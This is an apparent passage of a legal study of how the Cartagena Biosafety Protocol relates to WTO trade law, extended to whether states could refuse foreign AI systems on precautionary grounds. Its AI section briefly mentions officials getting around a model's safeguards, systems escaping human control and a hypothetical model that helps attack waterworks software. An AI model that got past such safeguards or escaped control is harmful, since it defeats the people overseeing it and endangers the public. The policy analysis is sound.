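In the invented maize case, the authority knows that the inserted gene could reach wild relatives, but not whether it would help them survive. Suppose the authority refuses the seed under Article 10(6) and the exporting country complains to the WTO.

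A defence under Article 5.1 would probably fail. The authority can show that the gene is likely to reach the wild plants, but not how likely it is to spread among them or what would follow. It could rely on the *EC–Biotech* panel's remark about assessments that identify uncertainties, though no ban has yet survived a challenge on that basis.

Article 5.7 offers a better defence. Any assessment of this maize in this country would depend on the missing data, and the exporter's trials took place where no wild relatives grow. The refusal should therefore meet the first condition, unless another country with the same wild relatives has already studied the gene's effects on them. It should also meet the second, because the survey, the greenhouse crosses and the sunflower experiment are available pertinent information.

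The refusal is more likely to fail because of what the authority does next. In its letter, the authority lists the data that would lead it to reconsider, but leaves the company to produce them. Under Article 5.7, the state must itself try to obtain them. It could commission a confined study of how well wild plants with the gene survive and reproduce, or ask a foreign research institute to run one, and set a date for reviewing the refusal when the results are due. Such a study might take three growing seasons. If the authority had done nothing by then, the refusal could still comply with the Protocol but would probably breach the SPS Agreement.

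## Which treaty prevails when the Protocol and trade law conflict

In the hypothetical maize case, the refusal could comply with the Protocol and still breach the SPS Agreement, because the importing state did nothing to fill the gap in the evidence. That state would then want to argue that the Protocol takes priority over trade law. The Protocol addresses this question mainly in its preamble, which each side could cite in its own favour.

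### Three paragraphs in the preamble

In the Centre for International Law text, three paragraphs of the preamble address the Protocol's relationship to other agreements. The first recognises that trade and environment agreements "should be mutually supportive". The second, the savings clause, rules out reading the Protocol as "implying a change in the rights and obligations" a state already has under other agreements. The third adds that the savings clause "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

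Mutual support draws little objection, but the savings clause and the paragraph on subordination conflict whenever the two treaties lead to different results. Suppose the SPS Agreement gives an exporting state a right to have an import refusal reviewed within a reasonable period, while the Protocol lets the importing state wait for new data. If the exporting state keeps its right, the Protocol looks subordinate, but if the importing state can rely on the Protocol, the exporting state's right has changed.

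Article 2(4), in the operative part of the treaty, lets a Party protect biodiversity more strictly than the Protocol calls for, provided it respects its "other obligations under international law". For a WTO member, those include the SPS Agreement. A member that banned every LMO without assessing any therefore could not use Article 2(4) as a defence against a trade complaint.

It is less clear whether Article 2(4) also covers an ordinary refusal under Article 10(6). An exporting state could argue that it does, because the Protocol permits refusals but never calls for one. The importing state could reply that Article 10(3) expressly provides for prohibition, and that the negotiators mentioned other international obligations in Articles 2(4) and 26 but not in the certainty clauses. The importing state's argument is stronger, since the exporting state's reading would treat almost every restriction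 under the Protocol as extra protection. But winning this point would not settle the dispute, because the savings clause applies to the whole Protocol.

### Why negotiators accepted the contradiction

*Treaties in Collision?* (Saffrin 2003) describes three camps in the negotiations. Saffrin was legal counsel to the US delegation, so the account comes from one side. The Miami Group wanted a clear savings clause. The European Union wanted no such clause, in which case the later treaty would normally prevail. Koester's compromise text borrowed a formula from the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which earlier agreements would prevail unless exercising rights under them would seriously damage or threaten biodiversity. Most developing countries accepted that formula in Cartagena.

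The United States worried that, because biotechnology touches so many subjects, the negotiators might accidentally change other treaties, such as those on plant pests or biological weapons. It also expected some governments to use the Protocol to escape WTO rules. Nearly every delegation said publicly that the Protocol would not alter other obligations, but Saffrin reports that a few privately hoped it would give them some leeway in meeting those obligations.

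The Appellate Body ruled against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef in 1998, less than a month before the fourth negotiating session, and the ruling hardened both sides' positions. Europeans had less room to compromise because the ruling was unpopular at home. The Americans suspected that the European Union wanted to use the Protocol to undo its defeat.

Midway through the final session in Montreal, the chair of the group working on the issue proposed a solution from the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Its preamble contains a savings clause, a paragraph on mutual support and a paragraph denying any hierarchy between agreements. The European Union resisted at first, but the delegates accepted the model in the last hours. Failure to agree on this issue alone could have prevented the Protocol, and the model gave each side a sentence it could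 quote at home.

The Protocol's negotiators changed one phrase from the Rotterdam text. The original wording, that there is no intention "to create a hierarchy", protects all the agreements equally. They replaced it with a statement only that the Protocol is not subordinate, which gives importing states a small textual advantage.

### The case for leaving trade obligations intact

Both sides rely on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose rules on interpretation and on successive treaties largely reflect customary law. Under Article 30(2), if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or that it is not to be considered incompatible with it, that other treaty prevails. Exporting states argue that the Protocol's savings clause is such a statement.

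Saffrin argues that the savings clause's position in the preamble makes no difference. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention does not specify where such a statement must appear, and Article 31 treats the preamble as part of the text that an interpreter must read. A savings clause does not need an operative article because it creates no new duty and only records how the parties understood the relationship between their treaties.

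On this view, the paragraph on subordination concerns the importance of environmental agreements, not which rule applies in a conflict. One treaty can be as important as another without changing the other's obligations. Saffrin also relies on the principle that an interpreter should give every clause a meaning. If the paragraph on subordination cancelled the savings clause, the Protocol would do the opposite of what its plainest sentence states.

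This argument is vulnerable because Saffrin's reading leaves the paragraph on subordination with almost no legal effect of its own. Importing states can invoke the same principle to insist that this paragraph must also have legal effect. They can add that "subordinate" is close in meaning to "subject to", the phrase that triggers the rule in Article 30(2), and that the Protocol therefore denies meeting the condition for that rule.

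Even so, the exporting states' case is strong. The savings clause is clear, and it matches what nearly all governments said in the negotiations. A WTO tribunal would probably also be reluctant to conclude from an ambiguous preamble that WTO rules no longer applied.

### The case for the Protocol as the later and more specific treaty

Importing states can argue that the savings clause and the paragraph on subordination cancel each other out. The default rule in Article 30(3) of the Vienna Convention would then apply, under which the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one. Governments concluded the SPS Agreement in 1994 and the Protocol in 2000, so between states that accepted both, the Protocol would prevail.

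The Protocol is also more specific than the SPS Agreement, which covers all kinds of pests, diseases and unsafe food. The Protocol deals only with LMOs and contains rules for uncertainty about them. Lawyers often prefer the more specific rule because they think it better reflects what states wanted on the subject. The footnotes to *The WTO's Use of Relevant Rules of International Law* (2007) mention specificity as a possible reason to give the Protocol priority.

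But these rules apply only if the treaties conflict. Saffrin favours a strict test, under which two provisions conflict only if they impose mutually exclusive obligations. Under this test, the certainty clauses do not conflict with trade law, because they permit a refusal but never require one. A state could comply with both treaties by admitting the maize, or by refusing it while commissioning research and reviewing the decision.

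Supporters of the Protocol can answer that a permission is of little use if another treaty forbids everything it permits. A broader definition of conflict covers any case where one treaty allows what another prohibits. This argument is persuasive in principle, but it helps less with Article 10(6), which allows an importing state to take a decision "as appropriate". An exporting state can argue that a decision is not appropriate if it breaks the importing state's other obligations.

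Timing can also work against the Protocol. The savings clause refers to "existing" agreements, which most naturally means those that existed when the Protocol was concluded. If two Parties later sign a trade agreement with stricter rules on evidence, the importing state can no longer argue that the Protocol prevails as the later treaty.

### Reading the two treaties together

Interpreters normally presume that states did not mean to contradict their earlier promises. The preamble's paragraph on mutual support supports this presumption, as does Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to take into account other relevant rules that apply between the parties.

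A WTO panel could read Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement in light of the Protocol. It could treat a careful Annex III assessment as good evidence of what scientists do not know, or consider the need to observe several generations of wild plants when deciding how long a "reasonable period" for review should be. The importing state would read its powers under Article 10(6) of the Protocol as subject to the research and review that Article 5.7 requires.

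Saffrin thinks all sides overestimated the savings clause, because both treaties call for scientific risk assessment and both allow some action when information is missing. It is hard to imagine a WTO tribunal condemning a state merely for requiring an assessment before the first import of modified seed, as the Protocol does. Saffrin also noted in 2002 that no tribunal had found a multilateral environmental agreement, or a measure taken to carry one out, in breach of WTO rules.

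The most practical position for a government deciding on an import is to comply with both treaties, which means following the stricter one where they differ. The SPS Agreement is stricter on research and review, so this position favors trade law there, and the importing state gives up some of the freedom that the Protocol seemed to offer.

Reading the two treaties together does not resolve every conflict. If good studies still leave a wide range of possible harm, Article 10(6) of the Protocol may cover a refusal that Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement does not, and the state would have to defend the refusal under the SPS Agreement's ordinary rules. The Protocol would also be little help to a state that banned imported modified maize seed while its own farmers planted the same maize, because it does not clearly permit such discrimination.

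### The panel's ruling in *EC–Biotech*

In *EC–Biotech*, the European Communities asked the WTO panel to interpret the WTO agreements in light of the Protocol. The panel accepted that a treaty such as the Protocol is a rule of international law. It then had to decide whether the Protocol was "applicable in the relations between the parties", as Article 31(3)(c) requires.

The panel read "the parties" as the states bound by the treaty under interpretation, which for WTO agreements means all WTO members. It noted that the Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state bound by a treaty, and that another article uses "parties to a dispute" to mean the litigants. The panel also stressed that Article 31(3)(c) is mandatory, so if several readings of a WTO rule are possible, the interpreter has to choose the one that fits better with the other applicable rules. The panel saw no reason why a sovereign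 state would let a treaty it had rejected affect its rights in this way.

None of the three complaining states had ratified the Protocol, so the panel held that it did not have to take the Protocol into account. Argentina and Canada had signed it, and the United States participated in the Biosafety Clearing-House, but this did not change the panel's conclusion. The panel held the same for the Convention on Biological Diversity, because the United States had never ratified it.

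The panel limited its ruling in two ways. It expressly left open what it could do if all the states in a dispute had accepted another treaty and wanted the panel to use it, but some other WTO members had not accepted it. It also said that a panel may consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, for evidence of what words ordinarily mean. The European side had listed several articles of the Protocol without explaining how they bore on the WTO rules, and the panel found no need to rely on them.

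The panel also declined to decide whether precaution has become a general principle of international law, a question it considered unsettled and unnecessary to its decision. Such a principle might bind states that never joined the Protocol. The European side argued that precaution had become one, while the United States replied that it has no single agreed wording and is only an "approach".

### Criticism of the ruling

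Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Europe and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy said the ruling undermined the Protocol, according to Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*. A study group of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the Vienna Convention's text, made a more technical criticism. In a 2006 report cited in *The WTO's Use of Relevant Rules of International Law*, the group argued that the panel had kept WTO law consistent at the expense of the wider treaty system.

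WTO membership is so broad that hardly any environmental treaty could include every member. Some members, such as Hong Kong, are separate customs territories and cannot join treaties like the Convention on Biological Diversity. If "the parties" means every WTO member, a tribunal could almost never use Article 31(3)(c) to consider an environmental treaty in a trade case. The study group proposed letting a tribunal refer to another treaty if all the states in the dispute have accepted it.

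Defenders of the panel can reply that a WTO rule should mean the same thing for everyone. Under the study group's test, Article 5.7 might allow Kenya more caution towards Brazilian seed than towards identical American seed, because Brazil is a Party to the Protocol and the United States is not. Treating exporters of the same product differently is a real drawback, though states that sign different treaties already have different obligations to different partners.

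The study group's test is better because it respects the consent of the states in the dispute without making Article 31(3)(c) useless. But it would not have changed the result in *EC–Biotech*, since none of the three complaining states had joined the Protocol. The panel's broader definition of "the parties" was therefore unnecessary to the outcome, as the 2007 commentary *WTO and MEAs* suggests, and a later panel could depart from it.

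Nobody appealed, so the Appellate Body had no chance to clarify the point. It had been more open to outside treaties in a 1998 case about shrimp fishing and sea turtles, when it used environmental agreements to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" includes living creatures, although some of the disputing states had not accepted all of them. The *EC–Biotech* panel reasoned that the Appellate Body had used those agreements to find the meaning of words, not because it had a duty to apply them.

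### Three pairings of states

The practical effect depends on which of the two states has joined the Protocol. The examples below are invented, and all the states in them belong to the WTO.

| Parties to the Protocol | Example | Rules that bind both states | Where the exporting state can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | Kenya refuses Brazilian seed | The Protocol and the WTO agreements | The WTO, or the procedures under the Protocol and the Convention |
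| Only the importing state | Kenya refuses American seed | The WTO agreements | The WTO |
| Neither state | Argentina refuses American seed | The WTO agreements | The WTO |

The meaning of the savings clause could decide a case only if both states are Parties to the Protocol. If Kenya refused Brazilian seed, it could argue that Brazil had itself accepted Article 10(6). Under the study group's test, a WTO panel could then use the Protocol to interpret the SPS Agreement. Under the *EC–Biotech* panel's definition, it would not have to, though that panel left open whether a panel may choose to do so.

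Kenya would find it harder to use the Protocol as a complete defence. A WTO panel can hear only claims under the WTO agreements. *International Trade Law*, a chapter on how WTO tribunals treat environmental law, explains that most scholars also think other treaties can have only a limited effect on the outcome. A minority points out that the WTO's rules on disputes limit the claims a panel can hear but do not expressly limit the law it can use to decide them.

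The Appellate Body's later case law supports the restrictive view. In *Peru–Agricultural Products* (2015), which concerned a free trade agreement, it considered that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and free trade areas prevail over the Vienna Convention's general rule on changing a treaty between only some of its parties. Brazil could argue by analogy that joining the Protocol did not change its WTO obligations or Kenya's.

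Brazil could instead use the procedures under the Protocol. Article 34 provides for cooperative compliance procedures, including advice and assistance. These are separate from the dispute procedures in Article 27 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which the states negotiate and may seek mediation. Arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice is compulsory only if both states have accepted it. Otherwise, either state can request conciliation, which produces a non-binding proposal. An exporting state that wants market access would normally choose the WTO.

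**Only the importing state is a Party.** If Kenya refused American seed, the Protocol could not reduce Kenya's trade obligations to the United States. Under Article 30(4) of the Vienna Convention, when only one of two states has joined a later treaty, the treaty that both have joined governs their relations. *Treaties in Collision?* (2002), the article's first published version, points out in a footnote that this holds whatever the savings clause means.

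A panel could still consult the Protocol to understand a term, and Kenya could cite its Annex III assessment as scientific evidence, but the assessment would have to meet the SPS Agreement's conditions. Disputes like this one, between a party to the Protocol and a non-party, matter most in practice because most of the Miami Group never joined. The savings clause, argued over for years, therefore makes little difference to the disputes that importing states have most reason to fear.

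Argentina and the United States are not Parties to the Protocol, so if Argentina refused American seed, neither government could rely on the certainty clauses. Argentina would have to defend its refusal with a risk assessment or under Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement. It could cite the Protocol as evidence of how other governments understand a scientific term, but that evidence would be weak if the WTO agreement already made the term's meaning clear.

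Some pairs of states also have a regional trade agreement with its own dispute panels, as the United States and Mexico do under the USMCA. The exporting state may then be able to choose between those panels and the WTO. If either state is outside the WTO and the two have no other trade agreement, the exporting state has no trade tribunal to use.

A WTO ruling may also remain unenforced. The Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, but a losing state can still file one, which prevents the WTO from adopting the panel's report and making it binding. Some members, including Brazil, Canada, the European Union and Mexico, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Kenya could therefore appeal a ruling in favour of the United States and so block it. That would not protect Kenya from economic pressure outside the WTO, and a small exporting country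 might prefer making a deal to fighting a case.

### Biotechnology terms in newer trade agreements

Exporting states have increasingly sought such deals. NASDA (2025), the association of US state agriculture departments, complained in a letter that some trading partners delay new crops for years with redundant or unscientific requirements. If American farmers plant a crop before those partners approve it, traces of it in a shipment can close a whole market. Schaefer (2024), in *Gene Edited Crops and Food and the Bold Path Forward*, argues that WTO litigation over gene-edited crops will be ineffective and that the United States should instead negotiate terms on approval and labelling, beginning with bilateral or regional agreements.

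The European Union and Canada took a similar route after *EC–Biotech*. In 2009 they settled their part of the dispute by setting up a regular dialogue on biotechnology, which they later wrote into their trade agreement. One of the agreement's aims is to promote "efficient science-based approval processes". An accompanying instrument reaffirms both sides' existing commitments on precaution, which critics had feared the agreement would weaken in Europe. The European Union did not promise that Canadian approval would be enough for a crop to be admitted.

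Earlier American agreements also dealt with procedure. USTR's *United States–Mexico Trade Fact Sheet* describes the two countries' 2018 agreement, which became part of the USMCA, as the first version of their trade deal to address agricultural biotechnology specifically. In January 2020 China promised the United States a transparent review process based on science and risk. USTR's *Fact Sheet Agricultural Biotechnology* says reviews of products for animal feed or further processing are to take no more than 24 months on average. China, a Party to the Protocol, can still refuse a product under such a deadline.

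The United States has since negotiated bilateral agreements on reciprocal trade, such as the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States of America and Taiwan*, which the two sides' representative offices, AIT and TECRO, concluded. Taiwan is not a Party to the Protocol, so it has no discretion under the certainty clauses to give up. For a partner that is a Party, the effect of an agreement depends on its exact commitments.

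Promising to treat an American risk assessment as sufficient would restrict the partner more than promising to review applications promptly and on scientific grounds, which the SPS Agreement already largely requires. In the maize case, the authority's main objection is that nobody has studied the local wild relatives, and it could hardly maintain that objection after agreeing that a foreign assessment was enough.

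If the partner promised to admit every organism that American regulators had approved, it would give up almost all its discretion over American shipments. This would not breach the certainty clauses, because they permit a refusal but do not require one. But Article 24 of the Protocol requires trade with non-Parties to be consistent with the treaty's objective, which includes an adequate level of protection. Admitting seed without considering the local environment would be hard to reconcile with that objective. Article 14 is stricter for agreements between Parties, which must not provide less protection than the Protocol does.

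Other exporting countries could also claim the benefit of such a promise. The SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination between members where similar conditions prevail. If a country accepted a modified maize from the United States without its own review but required one for the same maize from Brazil, Brazil could ask why. The importing country would need a justification other than its deal with the United States.

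### What would settle the relationship

A ruling could settle part of the question if one Party challenged another's refusal under Article 10(6) at the WTO and the case went to appeal. The tribunal would have to decide whether it could use a treaty that both states had accepted but many WTO members had not. But the ruling would formally bind only those two states and would not give the United States any obligations under the Protocol.

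An agreement among WTO members would reach further. They tried to negotiate one in the Doha Round, which began in 2001 with a mandate to clarify how WTO rules relate to "specific trade obligations" in environmental agreements. Governments abandoned the talks in 2015 without an agreement. Even an agreement might not have helped much here, because the mandate covered obligations and the certainty clauses only grant permissions. The mandate also protected members that had not joined the environmental treaty.

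The Parties to the Protocol could adopt their own interpretation of the savings clause. That would clarify what they owe each other under the Protocol, but it could not change the SPS Agreement for the other WTO members.

WTO members could instead adopt an official interpretation of Article 5.7. It could specify that a refusal based on an Annex III assessment meets the article's first two conditions if the assessment identifies the missing evidence, and how much research a poor country must do itself. This would settle the matter for both Parties and non-Parties. Members can adopt such interpretations by a three-quarters majority, but they usually decide by consensus, and large crop exporters have little reason to agree.

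## Whether a similar clause could let states refuse foreign AI systems

Since 2023 several governments have used laws on personal data, online content and government purchasing to block foreign AI services, without any treaty clause like Article 10(6). A clause on scientific uncertainty would matter mainly when a government fears that a system could cause severe harm but nobody can yet measure the danger.

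### What governments have blocked so far

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante saw no legal basis for training the system on personal data and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later.

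MTM's *Italy blocks access to Chinese AI app DeepSeek over privacy concerns* compares that case with the authority's action against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante (2025) gave the companies behind DeepSeek 20 days to say what information they had used to train the system. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted their use of Italian users' data. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* identifies the legal basis as Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority limit or ban data processing. The Garante acted on missing information that DeepSeek could have supplied, whereas the Protocol's certainty clauses concern gaps in what scientists know.

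In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People had used it to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, according to the trade news site Marketing-Interactive. *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (The Star, 2026) reports that in late January Indonesia was keeping the block in place until xAI complied.

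Malaysia's regulator came closest to the language of precaution. It called its block "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings continued, according to Michigan Public (2026). Marketing-Interactive also quotes its complaint that the company had not dealt with the "inherent risks" of the tool's design. But the regulator had already found repeated misuse, so it was responding to a known harm.

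Other governments have restricted only their own use. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) lists the grounds as data sent to servers in China, potential malware and overall risk to federal systems. The order, which rests on a 2018 law about federal supply chains, warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department acted on an uncertain danger, but only in deciding what to run on government computers, and it did not restrict private use.

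Sweden's government offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff computers in October 2026 (Euronews, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), the offices were worried about information security when using systems whose developers they had no agreement with. They still allowed Microsoft's Copilot, and some staff could reach the blocked systems through an internal platform.

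None of the importing governments above had claimed that a foreign AI system might cause a catastrophe whose likelihood nobody could estimate. The closest case came from an exporting country. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

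### Which trade rules would apply

The SPS Agreement does not cover most of what governments fear from AI, such as cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a system, so a state that refuses an AI system cannot normally use the provisional measures in Article 5.7. Which other WTO agreements apply depends on how the system reaches its users. No WTO tribunal has yet ruled on a restriction on an AI system, so what follows about AI is inference from older cases.

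When people use a foreign chatbot over the internet, the main trade agreement that applies is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each WTO member lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. A member that has promised nothing in a sector may keep foreign suppliers out, though it must generally treat all other members' suppliers alike. Many members opened computer services in the 1990s, but it is unsettled whether those promises cover a modern AI system.

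*US–Gambling* (2005) shows that an old trade commitment can cover a service the state did not mean to include. Antigua and Barbuda, which had an online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" but argued that this did not include gambling. The Appellate Body held that it did, and that a ban on remote supply amounts to a limit of zero on the number of suppliers, which the GATS forbids in a sector that a member has opened without reservation. A state that opened computer services could face the same argument if it blocked a foreign AI system.

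The state could then turn to the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, which cover measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. The United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals and order, because remote betting made fraud, money laundering and gambling by children harder to control. It still lost, because it had not shown that it also applied the ban to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A government that blocked a foreign AI system but let a domestic company offer an equally capable one would have the same problem. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of every model, whatever its origin, and such a rule would be much easier to defend.

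Article XIV does not require a formal risk assessment, but it has no special provision for insufficient evidence. The state must show that its measure is necessary. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), which concerned a similar exception for goods, the Appellate Body let a government rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority opinion (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). That would help a government that could cite serious researchers who fear a particular system. But asbestos was already known to cause cancer, and scientists disagreed about much narrower points than whether it was dangerous.

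Physical products that contain AI fall under the rules on goods. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) mentions an American bar on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies if a government sets requirements for a product's characteristics, such as a rule that robots must have a stop button. The requirements may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, and the government must consider the risk of not achieving that aim. This leaves some room for caution, but this agreement also has no equivalent of Article 5.7.

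Governments often prefer to justify such refusals on security grounds. The WTO agreements let a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this alone. Under the panel's reading, a hostile state's use of an AI system during a crisis could qualify. The risk that a foreign company's model might cause an accident probably would not, because it is a danger from a product rather than a breakdown in relations between states. China's foreign ministry made a related complaint about the DeepSeek order, objecting to "overstretching" national security.

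A government's own purchases are easier to control. The GATS rules on market access do not apply to them, and the separate WTO agreement on government procurement binds only the members that have joined it. China has not joined.

Digital terms in newer trade agreements can further limit a state's options. In an October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services, and not to demand source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing, but a temporary block in response to misuse of one tool is hardly discrimination. The second promise could restrict an authority that wanted to inspect a model before admitting it. The European Union and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in May 2025 with a similar ban on demanding source code, but it lets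 regulators request the code for an investigation or a conformity check. It is unclear under either agreement whether a model's trained parameters count as source code.

### Whether precaution already extends to AI

A new clause would be unnecessary if international law already required states to be cautious about AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that it does. They start from environmental law, where treaties on the climate, the sea and biodiversity all contain some form of precaution. States then extended precaution to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and European courts applied it to medicines. It was always partly meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". The professors conclude that precaution now covers any existential risk to humanity.

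Druzin and colleagues also argue that states have a duty to regulate AI. They derive it from the right to life in human rights law and a 2011 ruling by an international tribunal on the law of the sea, which held that states must take precautions over seabed mining where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. They would also place the burden of proof on developers, who know their systems best and could be kept off the market until they understood the dangers. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* calls reversing the burden of proof the most controversial part of the precautionary principle. The International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty in a 2010 case about pulp mills, and Druzin and colleagues concede that it lacks sufficient international support.

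A government that only wants to refuse a system needs less than this. Druzin and colleagues describe a weaker interpretation of precaution, which justifies restrictions without requiring them, much as the certainty clauses do. Precaution in this sense can help shield a state from claims under trade law.

It is hard to infer a general rule from particular treaties. Principle 15 concerns "environmental degradation", and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom the paper cites as an opposing view, argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law applies only to the environment. States may also have written precaution into agreements on fish, chemicals and modified crops because they could not count on a general rule. The hormones case showed that precaution does not override ordinary treaty interpretation "without a clear textual directive to that effect". A state that expects a trade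 complaint would therefore be much safer with a clause on AI than relying on general law.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a partly similar clause, which requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause does not require parties to impose a moratorium or ban, and it does not address uncertain evidence or imports.

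### The Protocol's elements, moved to AI

| Element | In the Protocol | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Organisms made with modern biotechnology | Systems above a threshold of training computation or tested ability |
| Border crossing | The first intentional shipment | The first offer to users in the territory, including remote access |
| Notifier | The exporter or exporting state | The company that offers the system |
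| Risk assessment | Annex III, applied to the local environment | Tests of dangerous abilities, plus a study of what the system could damage locally |
| Insufficient information | A gap in knowledge about the extent of harm | A gap in knowledge about the existence or extent of harm |
| Register | The Biosafety Clearing-House | A public list of decisions, without details that would help attackers |
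| Review | When new information appears | On new information, after a major update and on a fixed date |

The systems such a clause would cover are hard to define because "frontier" is relative. A frontier AI system may be ordinary two years later, whereas an organism made by inserting a gene remains an LMO. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A fixed threshold like this is easy to check but can miss dangerous models, because developers can train one model on another's outputs, a technique called distillation, and obtain similar abilities with less computation. Bot Mutiny describes a September 2026 advisory in which American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. A threshold would need a second test based on what the system can do, and the parties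 would have to update it often.

Deciding who must notify the importing state raises a question of jurisdiction. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, though Italians were using its chatbot. A clause would have to count a company as operating wherever it knowingly offers a system to users. The importing state also could not always count on help from the exporting one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that the US administration had not published its new framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could not let a foreign authority test an unreleased model.

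The analogy is weakest in risk assessment. Keeping modified seed out of a country largely keeps out the gene, but an AI system can harm a country that never admitted it. Criminals abroad could use a model to attack the country's hospitals, and a refusal would not stop a system that had escaped human control. A ban on local use helps mainly against dangers that arise locally, for example if a power company gave the system control of its grid. The importing state's authority should therefore assess both how large the danger is and how much of it a refusal would remove.

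The phrase about insufficient information also needs a change. Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks that they accept but cannot quantify, and risks whose existence they dispute. They place human extinction through AI in the disputed group. Read strictly, the certainty clauses cover doubt only about the extent of a harm, so a clause copied word for word might not cover the harms that worry people most. But a clause that covered every imagined harm would let a government refuse any AI system. A workable compromise is to require the state to describe a plausible way the harm could happen.

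AI developers also hold much of the relevant evidence. If a company withholds test results, the authority should treat the notification as incomplete rather than as a case of scientific uncertainty.

A register of decisions would help smaller states learn from larger ones, as the Clearing-House was meant to do. The Clearing-House's poor record on published refusals is a reason to make a refusal valid only once it is published. Some facts would have to stay confidential, since a full account of how officials got around a model's safeguards would help attackers.

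### A model clause and an invented release

No government has proposed the clause below. It is an original draft for illustration, based on Article 10(6) with elements of trade law.

> 1. A provider shall notify a Party at least 60 days before it first offers a frontier AI system to users in that Party's territory, and supply its safety test results.
>
> 2. If scientists do not know enough to establish whether the system could cause serious harm in that territory, or how great the harm would be, the Party may still refuse the system or attach conditions to its use.
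>
> 3. The Party shall publish reasons that identify how the harm could occur, what information is missing and why milder measures would not suffice. It shall apply the same standard to comparable domestic systems.
>
> 4. The Party shall seek the missing information and review its decision within twelve months. A refusal lapses if the Party does not review it in time.

Paragraph 2 covers uncertainty about whether harm exists, which the Protocol's certainty clauses may not, but it requires the harm to be serious, as Principle 15 does. Paragraph 3 requires states to treat domestic systems the same way as foreign ones, which answers the objection on which the United States lost *US–Gambling*. Paragraph 4 requires research and review, as Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement does and the Protocol does not. The Parties would also have to state clearly how the clause relates to their trade agreements,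 since the Protocol's savings clause did not settle how the Protocol relates to such agreements.

Suppose a foreign company notifies a small country on 3 January 2028 that it will offer a new model there from 3 March. The company's tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in common industrial software, but nobody has tested it on the control software that most of the country's waterworks use. The national authority asks for such a test, and the company answers that its own government will not allow one.

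The authority could justify a refusal on 1 March by explaining that an unskilled attacker might use the model to shut down pumping stations, that nobody knows how often such an attack would succeed, and that many stations have no manual backup. It could deny general access but let the waterworks' security staff test the model under supervision. Their tests would help supply the missing information before the review on 1 March 2029.

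The exporting state can reasonably answer that attackers outside the country can still use the model, so the refusal does little to protect the waterworks and deprives everyone else of a useful tool. The authority could reply that it has made attacks from inside the country harder, but this is a weak defence under a test of necessity. It could more easily defend letting the public use the model while forbidding the waterworks to connect it to their controls until someone had tested it. The clause also allows conditions of this kind, and in many cases they would be better than a refusal.

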